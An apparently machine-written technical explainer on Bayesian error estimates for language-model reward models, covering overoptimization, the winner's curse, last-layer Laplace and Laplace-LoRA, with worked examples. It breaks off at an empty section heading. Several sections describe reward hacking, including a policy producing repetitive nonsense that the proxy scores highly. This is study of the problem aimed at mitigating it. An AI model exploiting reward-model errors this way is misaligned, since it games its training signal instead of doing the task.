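# Bayesian low-rank adapters and Laplace approximations for language-model reward models

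## Why a reward model needs an error estimate

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for how well a response $y$ answers a prompt $x$. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human judges, who cannot read every response an assistant produces during training. The score comes without an error estimate. Bayesian methods supply one by replacing the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights. The spread of the scores that a response receives under this distribution measures how uncertain its score is. The full distribution is infeasible to compute for a model with billions of weights, so in practice it covers only the output layer or the small trainable matrices (low-rank adapters) that many developers add to a frozen model.

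A reward model needs an error estimate mainly because developers search for responses that score high, and such a search tends to find responses the model has overrated. A missing estimate would do little harm if developers only read the scores.

### Training on comparisons

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual construction. OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which produces word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number.

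The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, links the scalar to the rater's choice. If $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one, it assumes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

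This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A reward of 7.1 therefore has no meaning without the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and practitioners have to set the zero point by hand. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that demonstrations written by their labelers averaged 0. For the same reason, an error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount is harmless, because it cannot affect the choice among them.

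### Two ways of searching for high scores

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler method. Draw $n$ responses from the base model, score them all, keep the top one. The base model's weights stay as they were, but the procedure as a whole behaves like a new model whose outputs lean towards high reward. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probability of a response under the new model and under the old one. The standard formula is

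$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

A short derivation illustrates where the formula comes from. Let $u$ be the fraction of the base model's output that a response outscores on reward. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density, which is $\log n + (n-1)\cdot(-1/n)$. At $n = 12{,}500$ this is about 8.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because the divergence grows logarithmically, going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises it only from about 6 nats to about 10.

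The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Papers had treated it as exact for years. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The bound is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples. At $n = 12{,}500$, their condition requires every response to have a probability well below one in 150 million, which paragraph-length answers probably satisfy but one-word answers do not.

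The second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes the weights. The model being trained, which this literature calls the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective usually subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

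Best-of-n and PPO need very different amounts of KL divergence to reach the same reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human labelers found the two methods' outputs about equally good at the same average reward, although the PPO model had moved further from its starting point. A given number of nats of KL divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

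### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens when the search for high-reward responses goes on too long. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized the score of a smaller model, called the proxy reward, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

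The gold reward rose and then fell as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ increased. It followed $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-n and $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and drawing more samples past that point lowers the gold reward of the chosen response. Overoptimization is when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

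*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of a policy exploiting its reward model's errors. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, with a 7-billion-parameter model as gold. One prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. After long training, the policy's answer opens with a roughly grammatical sentence about donations and sponsorships, drifts into what companies should "ensure", and ends by repeating a few phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". It never names a company. The proxy reward for this text is 7.1 and the gold reward is −0.9. The proxy was very small and the run continued without regard to a stopping point, but in their best-of-$n$ experiments the gold score of responses chosen by the plain reward model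 also began to fall once $n$ was large.

These are old models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of training comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the best gold reward that any $n$ up to 8,192 could reach. It grew like $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is very slow. Their theory puts the gain over the base model at no more than

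$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of gold rewards and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, an illustrative choice, 500 times as many comparisons raise the data-limited ceiling by about 37%. The data clearly favour this form over growth like $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They barely separate it from plain $\log M$ for the smallest proxy ($R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990), though the gap is statistically significant for the larger ones.

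By the minimum in that bound, further optimization brings no gain once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, because the comparisons carry no more information about which responses are good. The InstructGPT team added a KL penalty to limit such over-optimization. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL, though they warned that the result could depend on hyperparameters. Even a well-chosen KL budget is incomplete protection, because it limits how far the policy moves on average and doesn't account for whether a particular response resembles anything the raters compared.

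### Why the top score is too high

Even if every reward were correct on average, with errors as likely to be positive as negative, the highest of $n$ rewards would be too high on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a short proof for the problem of picking the best arm of a randomized experiment. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the expected maximum of the estimates is at least the maximum of their expected values. The top-scoring response usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be positive. Economists call this overestimation the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has typically overestimated the prize.

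How large is the effect? Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, where the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent normal noise $Z$ with mean zero. Given a proxy score $\hat{x}$, the expected gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If $X$ and $Z$ both have standard deviation 1, the best of 12,500 responses has a proxy score about 5.5 above average, and half of that is noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same overstatement for systems that repeatedly adopt the best-measured change to themselves. The overstatement is $(1-h^2)$ times the winner's expected lead, where $h^2$ is the share of variance in the measurements that reflects real differences.

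In this simple case, however, the gold reward keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy. An error bar would be useless for choosing, because the correction shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Gao and colleagues did observe a decline in the gold reward, and concluded that either the noise takes a different form or something else is also going on.

Gold reward can decline as $n$ grows if the proxy's noise differs between responses. Suppose 99 of every 100 responses are of a familiar kind, with gold rewards of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy scores them with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The hundredth is strange, with a gold reward of −1 and a proxy error of standard deviation 3. With $n = 10$, the selected response is nearly always familiar, and its average gold reward is about 1.3. With $n = 12{,}500$, the pool contains around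 125 strange responses. The highest proxy score among them is near 6.8, compared with only about 4.4 among the familiar ones, so a strange response is selected almost every time and the gold reward drops to about −1. A selection rule could discount the strange responses if each score came with its own standard deviation, 0.5 or 3, but it can't identify them from the scores alone.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under best-of-n sampling, the true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable in the abstract, but their theorem also allows the true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Where there is a peak, they propose finding the $n$ at which it occurs and sampling no further. This precaution is sensible, but it sets one limit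 for the whole procedure and does not distinguish trustworthy high scores from dubious ones.

### Uncertainty from limited data

Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and would shrink with more data, is the kind that should differ between familiar and strange responses. Disagreement among raters is different because two people may keep preferring different answers however many comparisons a developer collects. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for this disagreement by assigning each choice a probability, so *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, treats all remaining uncertainty about the reward itself as epistemic.

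The definition excludes errors that raters make consistently. If raters consistently favour long answers over correct ones, a reward model trained on many of their comparisons will learn that preference with little epistemic uncertainty, so an error bar based on this uncertainty will not reveal the mistake. Experiments with a gold model cannot reveal it either, because the gold model both supplies the labels and judges the result.

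### Low-rank adapters

Putting a probability distribution over weights is much easier when there are few of them. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), was designed to make fine-tuning cheaper, and it happens to help here too. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, so that an input $a$ produces

$$h = W_0 a + BAa.$$

If $W_0$ is $n_{\mathrm{out}} \times n_{\mathrm{in}}$, then $B$ is $n_{\mathrm{out}} \times n_{\mathrm{lr}}$ and $A$ is $n_{\mathrm{lr}} \times n_{\mathrm{in}}$, where the rank $n_{\mathrm{lr}}$ is a small number such as 8. The adapter has $n_{\mathrm{lr}}(n_{\mathrm{in}} + n_{\mathrm{out}})$ weights, while the full matrix has $n_{\mathrm{in}} n_{\mathrm{out}}$. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights and the full matrix has 16.8 million, 256 times as many. *Bayesian Low-rank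 Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) reports using about 6 million adapter weights to fine-tune Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

### Ensembles, and the alternative

The usual way to get an error estimate is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. In the simplest ensemble, the models share data and architecture but use different random seeds, which set the initial values of the new weights and the order of the training examples. The mean of their scores serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The models should agree on responses similar to those in the training data, which constrain their scores, and can diverge on others. Two models' scores can also differ by a constant unrelated to uncertainty, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change the loss. *RewardUQ*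 therefore recommends a penalty during training that keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

A posterior over the weights of one model allows the same comparison without training the other members of an ensemble. It assigns a probability to every setting of the weights given the preference data, and settings that explain the data about equally well take the place of the ensemble's members. The Laplace approximation produces such a posterior after ordinary training by fitting a Gaussian around the trained weights. The developer keeps the existing reward model and its scores, and also obtains a variance for each prompt and response. The two approaches can be combined by fitting a posterior around every member of an ensemble, as Yang and colleagues did in 2024.

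## A Laplace posterior on the reward head

The last layer of a reward model, called the reward head, is usually linear. The layers below it turn a prompt and a response into a vector of features $z$, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of those features, $r = w^\top z$. If a developer holds the features fixed, the only unknowns are the weights in $w$, which number from a few hundred to a few thousand. The matrix describing the curvature of the loss is then small enough to compute exactly and invert.

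A Laplace approximation over these weights alone is called last-layer Laplace. It is the easiest version to follow, and the larger versions use the same steps.

### From a prior to a variance

The calculation starts from a prior, which is the distribution over weights before any comparisons are observed. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1} I)$. The precision $\lambda$ is the inverse of the prior variance, so a small $\lambda$ allows large weights.

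For comparison $i$, let $u_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus the features of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of the observed choice is $p_i = \sigma(w^\top u_i)$. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities gives the posterior, up to a constant. Its negative logarithm is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_i \log \sigma(w^\top u_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

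The weights $\hat{w}$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}$ are the MAP estimate, the most probable setting. A developer who trains the head on the usual loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights already has them.

This posterior is not Gaussian, because $\log\sigma$ is not quadratic. The Laplace approximation replaces $\mathcal{L}$ with its second-order Taylor expansion around $\hat{w}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top H (w-\hat{w}).$$

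There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. To find it, write $m = w^\top u$ for the reward difference in one comparison. The first derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$ and the second is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$. Each comparison therefore contributes $p(1-p)$ times $uu^\top$, and the prior contributes $\lambda I$:

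$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i u_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

Exponentiating the negative of the quadratic gives a Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(\hat{w}, H^{-1})$. A reward is a weighted sum of these Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is $\hat{w}^\top z$, the score the model already gave, and its variance is

$$\Lambda(x,y) = z^\top H^{-1} z.$$

Each comparison adds curvature only along its own direction $u$. The scaling factor is largest, at 1/4, when the model assigns each response a probability of 50%, and falls to about 0.05 when it assigns one response 95%. Which response won affects $H$ only through $\hat{w}$. In directions that few comparisons cover, $H$ is little more than $\lambda$, so its inverse is large.

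### Two responses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head has two features, detail and humour (real features have no such names), and $\lambda = 1$. In 40 comparisons, one response has one more unit of detail, $u = (1,0)$, and raters prefer the more detailed response in 30 of them. Two more comparisons differ by one unit of humour, $u = (0,1)$, and the raters split evenly.

The humour weight is 0 by symmetry. The detail weight solves $40\,\sigma(w) + w = 30$, which gives about 0.97, compared with $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ without the prior. At 0.97 the model predicts the more detailed response with probability 0.726, so each of the 40 comparisons contributes $0.726 \times 0.274 \approx 0.199$ to the curvature. Adding the prior gives $H \approx \mathrm{diag}(8.96, 1.5)$.

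Response A has features $(2, 0)$. Its reward is 1.95 and its variance is $4/8.96 \approx 0.45$. Response B is slightly more detailed and much funnier, with features $(2.2, 2)$. Its reward is 2.14, so it wins on score alone, but its variance is $4.84/8.96 + 4/1.5 \approx 3.21$. Most of that variance comes from humour, which the raters compared only twice.

The Gaussian approximation distorts these numbers very little here. The exact posterior variance of the humour weight, computed by numerical integration, is 0.70, and the Laplace value is 0.67. The loss for a linear head is also convex, so it has one minimum and $H$ always has an inverse. The loss for a whole network may have several minima, and its $H$ may not have an inverse.

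The choice of $\lambda$ matters much more. With $\lambda = 0.1$ instead of 1, the variance of A rises only from 0.45 to 0.52, while the variance of B more than doubles, to 7.30. The prior mostly determines the variance where there are almost no data and has little effect elsewhere.

### The variance of a difference

Choosing between A and B depends on the difference between their rewards. The variance of that difference depends on the difference of their features, $(0.2, 2)$, and comes to $0.04/8.96 + 4/1.5 \approx 2.67$. Adding the two variances gives 3.65, which is too large because both rewards depend on the same uncertain detail weight. If that weight is too high, both rewards are too high, and part of the error cancels in the difference.

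The correction is modest for A and B but large for responses that differ only in a well-studied feature. Take a response C with features $(3, 0)$, reward 2.92 and variance 1.00. Adding the variances of A and C gives a standard deviation of 1.20 for the gap between their rewards, and a 79% chance that C is better. The actual standard deviation, which accounts for their covariance, is 0.33, and the chance is 99.8%.

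*RewardUQ* bounds preference probabilities by pairing the upper end of one response's reward interval with the lower end of the other's. This adds the two standard deviations, which is always safe but can be very loose. For C and A, the sum is 1.67, which is five times too wide.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same posterior to the advantage, the quantity that reinforcement learning uses. In their setting, the advantage is a response's reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Its variance is $(z_j - \bar{z})^\top H^{-1}(z_j - \bar{z})$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the group's features. The probability that the advantage has the wrong sign is $\Phi(-|A_j|/s_j)$, where $A_j$ is the advantage, $s_j$ its standard deviation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution.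 For a group made up of responses A and B, this probability is 45%, so B's lead is almost no evidence that B is better.

### What comparisons cannot determine

A feature with the same value for both responses in every pair cancels in $u$, so comparisons add no curvature in its direction. Its weight keeps its prior mean of zero and prior variance of $1/\lambda$. The simplest example is the arbitrary zero point of the scores, which acts as a feature equal to 1 for every response. Features that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic or length, also cancel.

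These features don't affect the rewards, but they increase the variances. Suppose every response to the prompt in the example above also has a third feature with value 3. The variances of A and B rise by 9, to 9.45 and 12.21, but the variance of their difference is still 2.67.

Adding the same amount to every variance does no harm when a rule compares variances within one prompt. But it distorts standard deviations, which go from 0.67 and 1.79 to 3.07 and 3.49, shrinking the gap between them from 1.12 to 0.42. It also makes one prompt look more uncertain than another for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. Subtracting the group average from the features, as the advantage formula does, removes both problems.

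Theoretical work often removes the undetermined directions by assumption. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, require the weights to sum to zero so that the data can identify them. This is enough if the only undetermined change is adding the same amount to every weight. But in a language model's features, the directions that depend only on the prompt could point anywhere, so the constraint may not remove them.

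### Dropping the weights from the Hessian

The factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ depend on the current weights of the head. When the head changes, a developer has to recompute the whole sum. That is a nuisance in active learning, where the developer alternates between collecting a batch of labels and retraining. Das and colleagues keep the factors in their theory and drop them in the version they run on language models, which uses

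$$V = \sum_i u_i u_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

Each new comparison then adds one term and the old terms never change. *RewardUQ* adopts the same shortcut for its Bayesian linear head.

Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, $V$ overstates the curvature from the data at least fourfold. In the example $V = \mathrm{diag}(41, 3)$, and the variances shrink:

| | Features | Reward | Variance from $H$ | Variance from $V$ |
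|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | (2, 0) | 1.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Response B | (2.2, 2) | 2.14 | 3.21 | 1.45 |
| B minus A | (0.2, 2) | 0.19 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Dropping the weights reduces A's variance by a factor of 4.6 and B's by 2.2, because the prior's contribution to the curvature stays the same. The ratio of B's variance to A's therefore rises from 7 with $H$ to 15 with $V$, and a user cannot correct both variances by multiplying them by the same factor.

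The proof by Das and colleagues contains a fix. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$, and replace $\lambda$ with $\kappa\lambda$ in $V$. Then $H$ is at least $V/\kappa$ in every direction, so $\kappa\, z^\top V^{-1} z$ is never smaller than the true variance. The largest value among the example's comparisons is $\kappa = 5.02$, which gives 0.45 for A and 3.40 for B, close to the weighted values. In the theory, $\kappa$ is the maximum over all possible pairs and all allowed weights, so it can be very large.

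*RewardUQ*'s published formulas have a second mismatch, which works in the opposite direction. The training loss averages over the comparisons before adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, but the Hessian sums over them before adding $\lambda I$. With 62,000 comparisons and $\lambda = 0.01$, one of the values its search selected, the training penalty corresponds to a prior precision of about 620 on the scale of the sum. Taken literally, the Hessian formula uses 0.01 instead, so the variance in a direction without data is 62,000 times what the training penalty implies. *RewardUQ* multiplies the standard deviations by 0.5 for this head, and by 2 for its ensemble of small network heads, before turning them into bounds. A single factor can correct the overall size of the standard deviations, but not their relative sizes in directions with more or less data.

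A developer who trains the head once on a fixed dataset has little reason to take the shortcut, because computing the weighted sum requires only one pass over features they can store.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

The posterior also shows which new comparison would reduce the uncertainty most. In the example, if the fitted weights stayed the same, one more comparison on humour, at even odds, would cut B's variance from 3.21 to 2.83, while one more on detail would cut it only to 3.19.

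Das and colleagues turn this into a rule that asks raters about the pair with the largest $\sqrt{u^\top H^{-1} u}$, the standard deviation of the reward difference. They motivate it with a construction much like the example. Every prompt except one has a pair of responses whose features differ by $(1, 0)$, and the odd prompt's pair differs by $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A developer who labels a small random sample of prompts will probably miss the odd one, put all the weight on feature 1, and choose the wrong response for the odd prompt. The loss there does not shrink while the sample is small relative to the number of prompts. With their selection rule, the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. Both results concern the loss on the worst prompt. The random sampler's mistake on a single prompt would barely change the average loss over all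 prompts.

Their rule is related to D-optimal design, a classical method that picks measurements to maximize the determinant of the information matrix. By a standard identity, adding a comparison $u$ multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1 + u^\top V^{-1}u$, so the most uncertain pair is also the best one-step choice under that criterion. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten papers on choosing comparisons, including Das and colleagues', and notes that recent ones adapt D-optimal design in several ways.

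Das and colleagues tested the unweighted $V$, selecting pairs in batches. On film reviews, with GPT-2 features and labels from a sentiment classifier, a reward model trained on a selected 5% of the 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, using gemma-2b, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as judge, policies trained on the selected comparisons won about 60% of the time against policies trained on random ones. The design of the dialogue test favours careful selection, because the team filled more than half of the training pool with pairs that the judge scored almost equally. The rule also does not account for how predictable the label is. A pair with very different features can rank high even if the model gives one outcome a 99% probability, in which case the label will probably add little.

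Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, kept the exact weighted Hessian but computed it only for the reward head. Their reward model was built on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model from 2023, and its head has about 512 weights. The policy generated several candidate responses to each prompt, and the method chose two for labelling. PairRM, a published preference model, labelled the pairs in place of a human rater.

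The selection procedure, a form of Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw one set of head weights from the posterior and score all the candidates with it. The top scorer enters the comparison.
2. Give each remaining candidate an exploitation score, which is high if the candidate is likely to win comparisons, and an exploration score, which is high if the probability of the top scorer beating it has a large posterior variance.
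3. Mix the two scores with a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 (exploration only) and 1 (exploitation only), and choose the rival accordingly.

The baseline picked two responses at random. After 1,400 labelled pairs, its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 0.561, averaged over three runs. Cercola and colleagues tried five settings of $\alpha$, which scored between 0.577 and 0.597, with the best at $\alpha = 0.5$. With 3,500 pairs and a single run, the baseline reached 0.549 and the best setting, $\alpha = 1$, reached 0.635.

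All ten results with active selection beat their baseline, which is encouraging, but the size of the gain is much less certain. The best setting in each experiment is a maximum over five noisy accuracies, so the winner's curse applies to it too. The baseline also got slightly worse with two and a half times as much data, which gives an idea of the noise. The source of the gain is also unclear. At $\alpha = 1$ the rival's variance has no effect, and the posterior affects selection only through the random draw in step 1. No run in the tables pairs strong candidates using ordinary scores, so the improvement might come largely from comparing good responses with each other.

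Cercola and colleagues describe the model under the reward head as frozen, but in the language-model experiment they also trained its last two layers, about 6 million parameters. The features were therefore fitted to the same comparisons as the head, but the posterior is computed as if they were known. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and left training a policy on it, with human raters, to future work.

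### Software

The open-source library laplace-torch supports reward models. In its reward-modelling example, the user trains a network on pairs and then requests a Laplace approximation with the likelihood set to `reward_modeling`. During fitting, the library treats each pair as a two-way classification problem, which gives the Bradley-Terry loss because a softmax over two scores is the sigmoid of their difference. At prediction time, the model takes single responses and returns a mean and a variance for each.

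The toy example uses ten random comparisons and a network with one hidden layer, and it places the posterior over all the weights. The laplace package can also restrict the posterior to the last layer, but a developer should first check that this option works with the reward-modelling likelihood. The example returns a separate variance for each response, without the covariances needed to calculate the variance of a difference. The package's maintainers warn users not to expect the method to work automatically, and advise experimenting with the form of the Hessian and how the prior precision is tuned. The rewarduq package, released with *RewardUQ*, is a narrower alternative that includes a ready-made Bayesian linear head.

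All of these tools need the comparisons used to train the reward model, because $H$ is a sum over them. Developers who download someone else's reward model often don't have them. Ono and colleagues say this requirement distinguishes the Laplace posterior from their own method, which needs no training data and considers the worst case within a fixed distance of the trained head.

### When the features hide the problem

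Last-layer Laplace measures how unusual a response's features are, so it misses anything unusual about the response that the features don't capture. Suppose a response is fluent, detailed and wrong, and the frozen layers give it the same features as A, $(2, 0)$. It then gets the same reward as A, 1.95, and the same variance, 0.45. More comparisons along these two features would only make the model more confident in the score. Tuning $\lambda$ cannot separate the two responses either, because the head receives identical inputs.

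A linear head can also underestimate uncertainty when the features are near zero. The variance $z^\top H^{-1} z$ grows with the square of the features and is zero when they are all zero. A nonsense string that barely activates any feature would therefore get a reward near zero with almost no uncertainty, even if nothing like it appeared in the training data.

How serious this is depends on the features. *RewardUQ* found that heads on frozen features did markedly better when the underlying model had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general-purpose language model. That training presumably separates good responses from similar-looking bad ones, but it cannot do so for failures missing from its data.

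Ono and colleagues show that the squared sensitivity of an advantage to all of the model's parameters is the sum of a term from the head, $\lVert z_j - \bar{z}\rVert^2$, and a nonnegative term from the layers below. Considering the head alone can therefore only make a ranking look more robust than it is. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, they computed how far the head would have to move to flip the sign of each advantage, then perturbed all of the model's weights at random and recorded how often the sign survived. The rank correlation between this distance and the survival rate was 0.72, so the head was still informative about the whole model. Their measure uses plain distance in place of $H^{-1}$, so the result supports the Laplace variance only indirectly. Random perturbations also test how sensitive a model is to its weights, which may not reveal an error hidden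 by the features themselves.

Evidence from ensembles gives less support for limiting the posterior to the head. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensembles that varied only the last layer brought limited improvements, while ensembles of low-rank adapters did about as well in best-of-n sampling as ensembles of complete models. Adapters sit throughout the network, so uncertainty about their weights also produces uncertainty about the features the head receives.

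## Laplace-LoRA: a posterior over all the adapter weights

Laplace-LoRA extends the Gaussian posterior from the reward head to all the adapter weights, so it also covers uncertainty about the features. Yang and colleagues posted the method in 2023 and presented it at ICLR in 2024.

The main obstacle is the size of the full curvature matrix. Rank-8 adapters on Llama2-7B have about 6 million weights, so the matrix has about $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ entries, which would fill 144 terabytes at four bytes each. Most of the algorithm consists of ways to avoid constructing this matrix.

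### Gradients in place of features

The formulas for the reward head carry over with one substitution. Let $\theta$ be all the adapter weights, $\hat\theta$ their trained values, and $J(x,y)$ the gradient of the reward with respect to $\theta$ at $\hat\theta$. For small changes in the weights,

$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y) + J(x,y)\,(\theta - \hat\theta).$$

This is a linear model with one feature per adapter weight, and the features are the entries of $J$. If the posterior over the weights has covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of the reward is

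$$\Lambda(x,y) = J\,\Sigma\,J^\top.$$

Yang and colleagues designed the method for multiple-choice questions, where the model has one output per answer and $\Lambda$ is a matrix. A reward model has a single output, so $J$ is one row and $\Lambda$ is one number.

The Bradley-Terry model enters through $\Sigma$. Laplace-LoRA measures curvature with the Fisher information, which is the average outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself. The average runs over the labels that the model itself predicts. For one pair, let $u = J(x,y_w) - J(x,y_l)$ and let $p$ be the predicted probability that $y_w$ wins. If $y_w$ wins, the gradient is $(1-p)u$. If $y_l$ wins, it is $-pu$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

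$$p(1-p)^2\,uu^\top + (1-p)p^2\,uu^\top = p(1-p)\,uu^\top,$$

and adding the prior gives

$$\Sigma = \Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,u_iu_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

In their 2024 paper applying Laplace-LoRA to reward models, Yang and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model provides a classification likelihood, but they do not work through this step.

This expression is the exact Hessian for a linear head, but a network's Hessian has a further term, $-(1-p)\nabla^2\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, because its reward is nonlinear in the weights. That term can make the curvature negative in some directions, and the Hessian then can't be the precision matrix of a Gaussian. The Fisher information omits the term, so with $\lambda > 0$ the inverse always exists.

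The Fisher term is easy to get wrong. Squaring the ordinary training gradient, which uses the observed label, gives a weight of $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.95$ that is 0.0025 instead of 0.0475, or 19 times too small. The formula printed in the 2023 paper also omits the logarithm, and using it as written would give a weight of $p^2(1-p)^2$. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies Laplace-LoRA, includes the logarithm in its formula.

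### One block per matrix

The first simplification is to ignore curvature between different weight matrices, which leaves one block per matrix. Yang and colleagues treat an adapter $BA$ as two linear layers, $A$ followed by $B$, so each has its own block. For a rank-8 adapter with 4096 inputs, $A$ has 32,768 weights, so its block still has about 1.07 billion entries.

KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the block smaller. Suppose a linear layer with weights $W$ takes an input $a$ and produces $Wa$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $ga^\top$. Flattened into a vector and multiplied by its own transpose, it gives exactly $(aa^\top)\otimes(gg^\top)$. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The true block sums these products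 over $N$ examples, and KFAC replaces the sum with a single product:

$$F_\ell \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_n a_na_n^\top\Big)\otimes\Big(\sum_n \mathbb{E}[g_ng_n^\top]\Big).$$

For $A$, the input factor is 4096 × 4096 and the gradient factor is 8 × 8. For $B$, the sizes are swapped.

KFAC replaces the average product of squared inputs and squared gradients with the product of their averages, which is accurate when the size of the input is unrelated to the size of the gradient. In an invented example with one input $a$ and one output gradient $g$, half the examples have $a^2 = 4$ and $g^2 = 0.01$, and the other half have $a^2 = 1$ and $g^2 = 0.25$. The average product is 0.145, but the product of the averages is 0.325, so KFAC overstates the curvature more than twofold and makes the variance too small. Gradients are small on comparisons that the model finds easy, so any feature that is typically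 large on easy comparisons could cause this error.

In a reward model, the same adapter acts on every token of both responses, so the gradient for one pair is a sum of many $ga^\top$ terms, with opposite signs for the two responses. An implementation that treats the tokens as separate examples loses the cancellation between the responses and counts curvature in directions that the comparison doesn't constrain. Yang and colleagues do not describe how they handled this.

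### Keeping the large factor small

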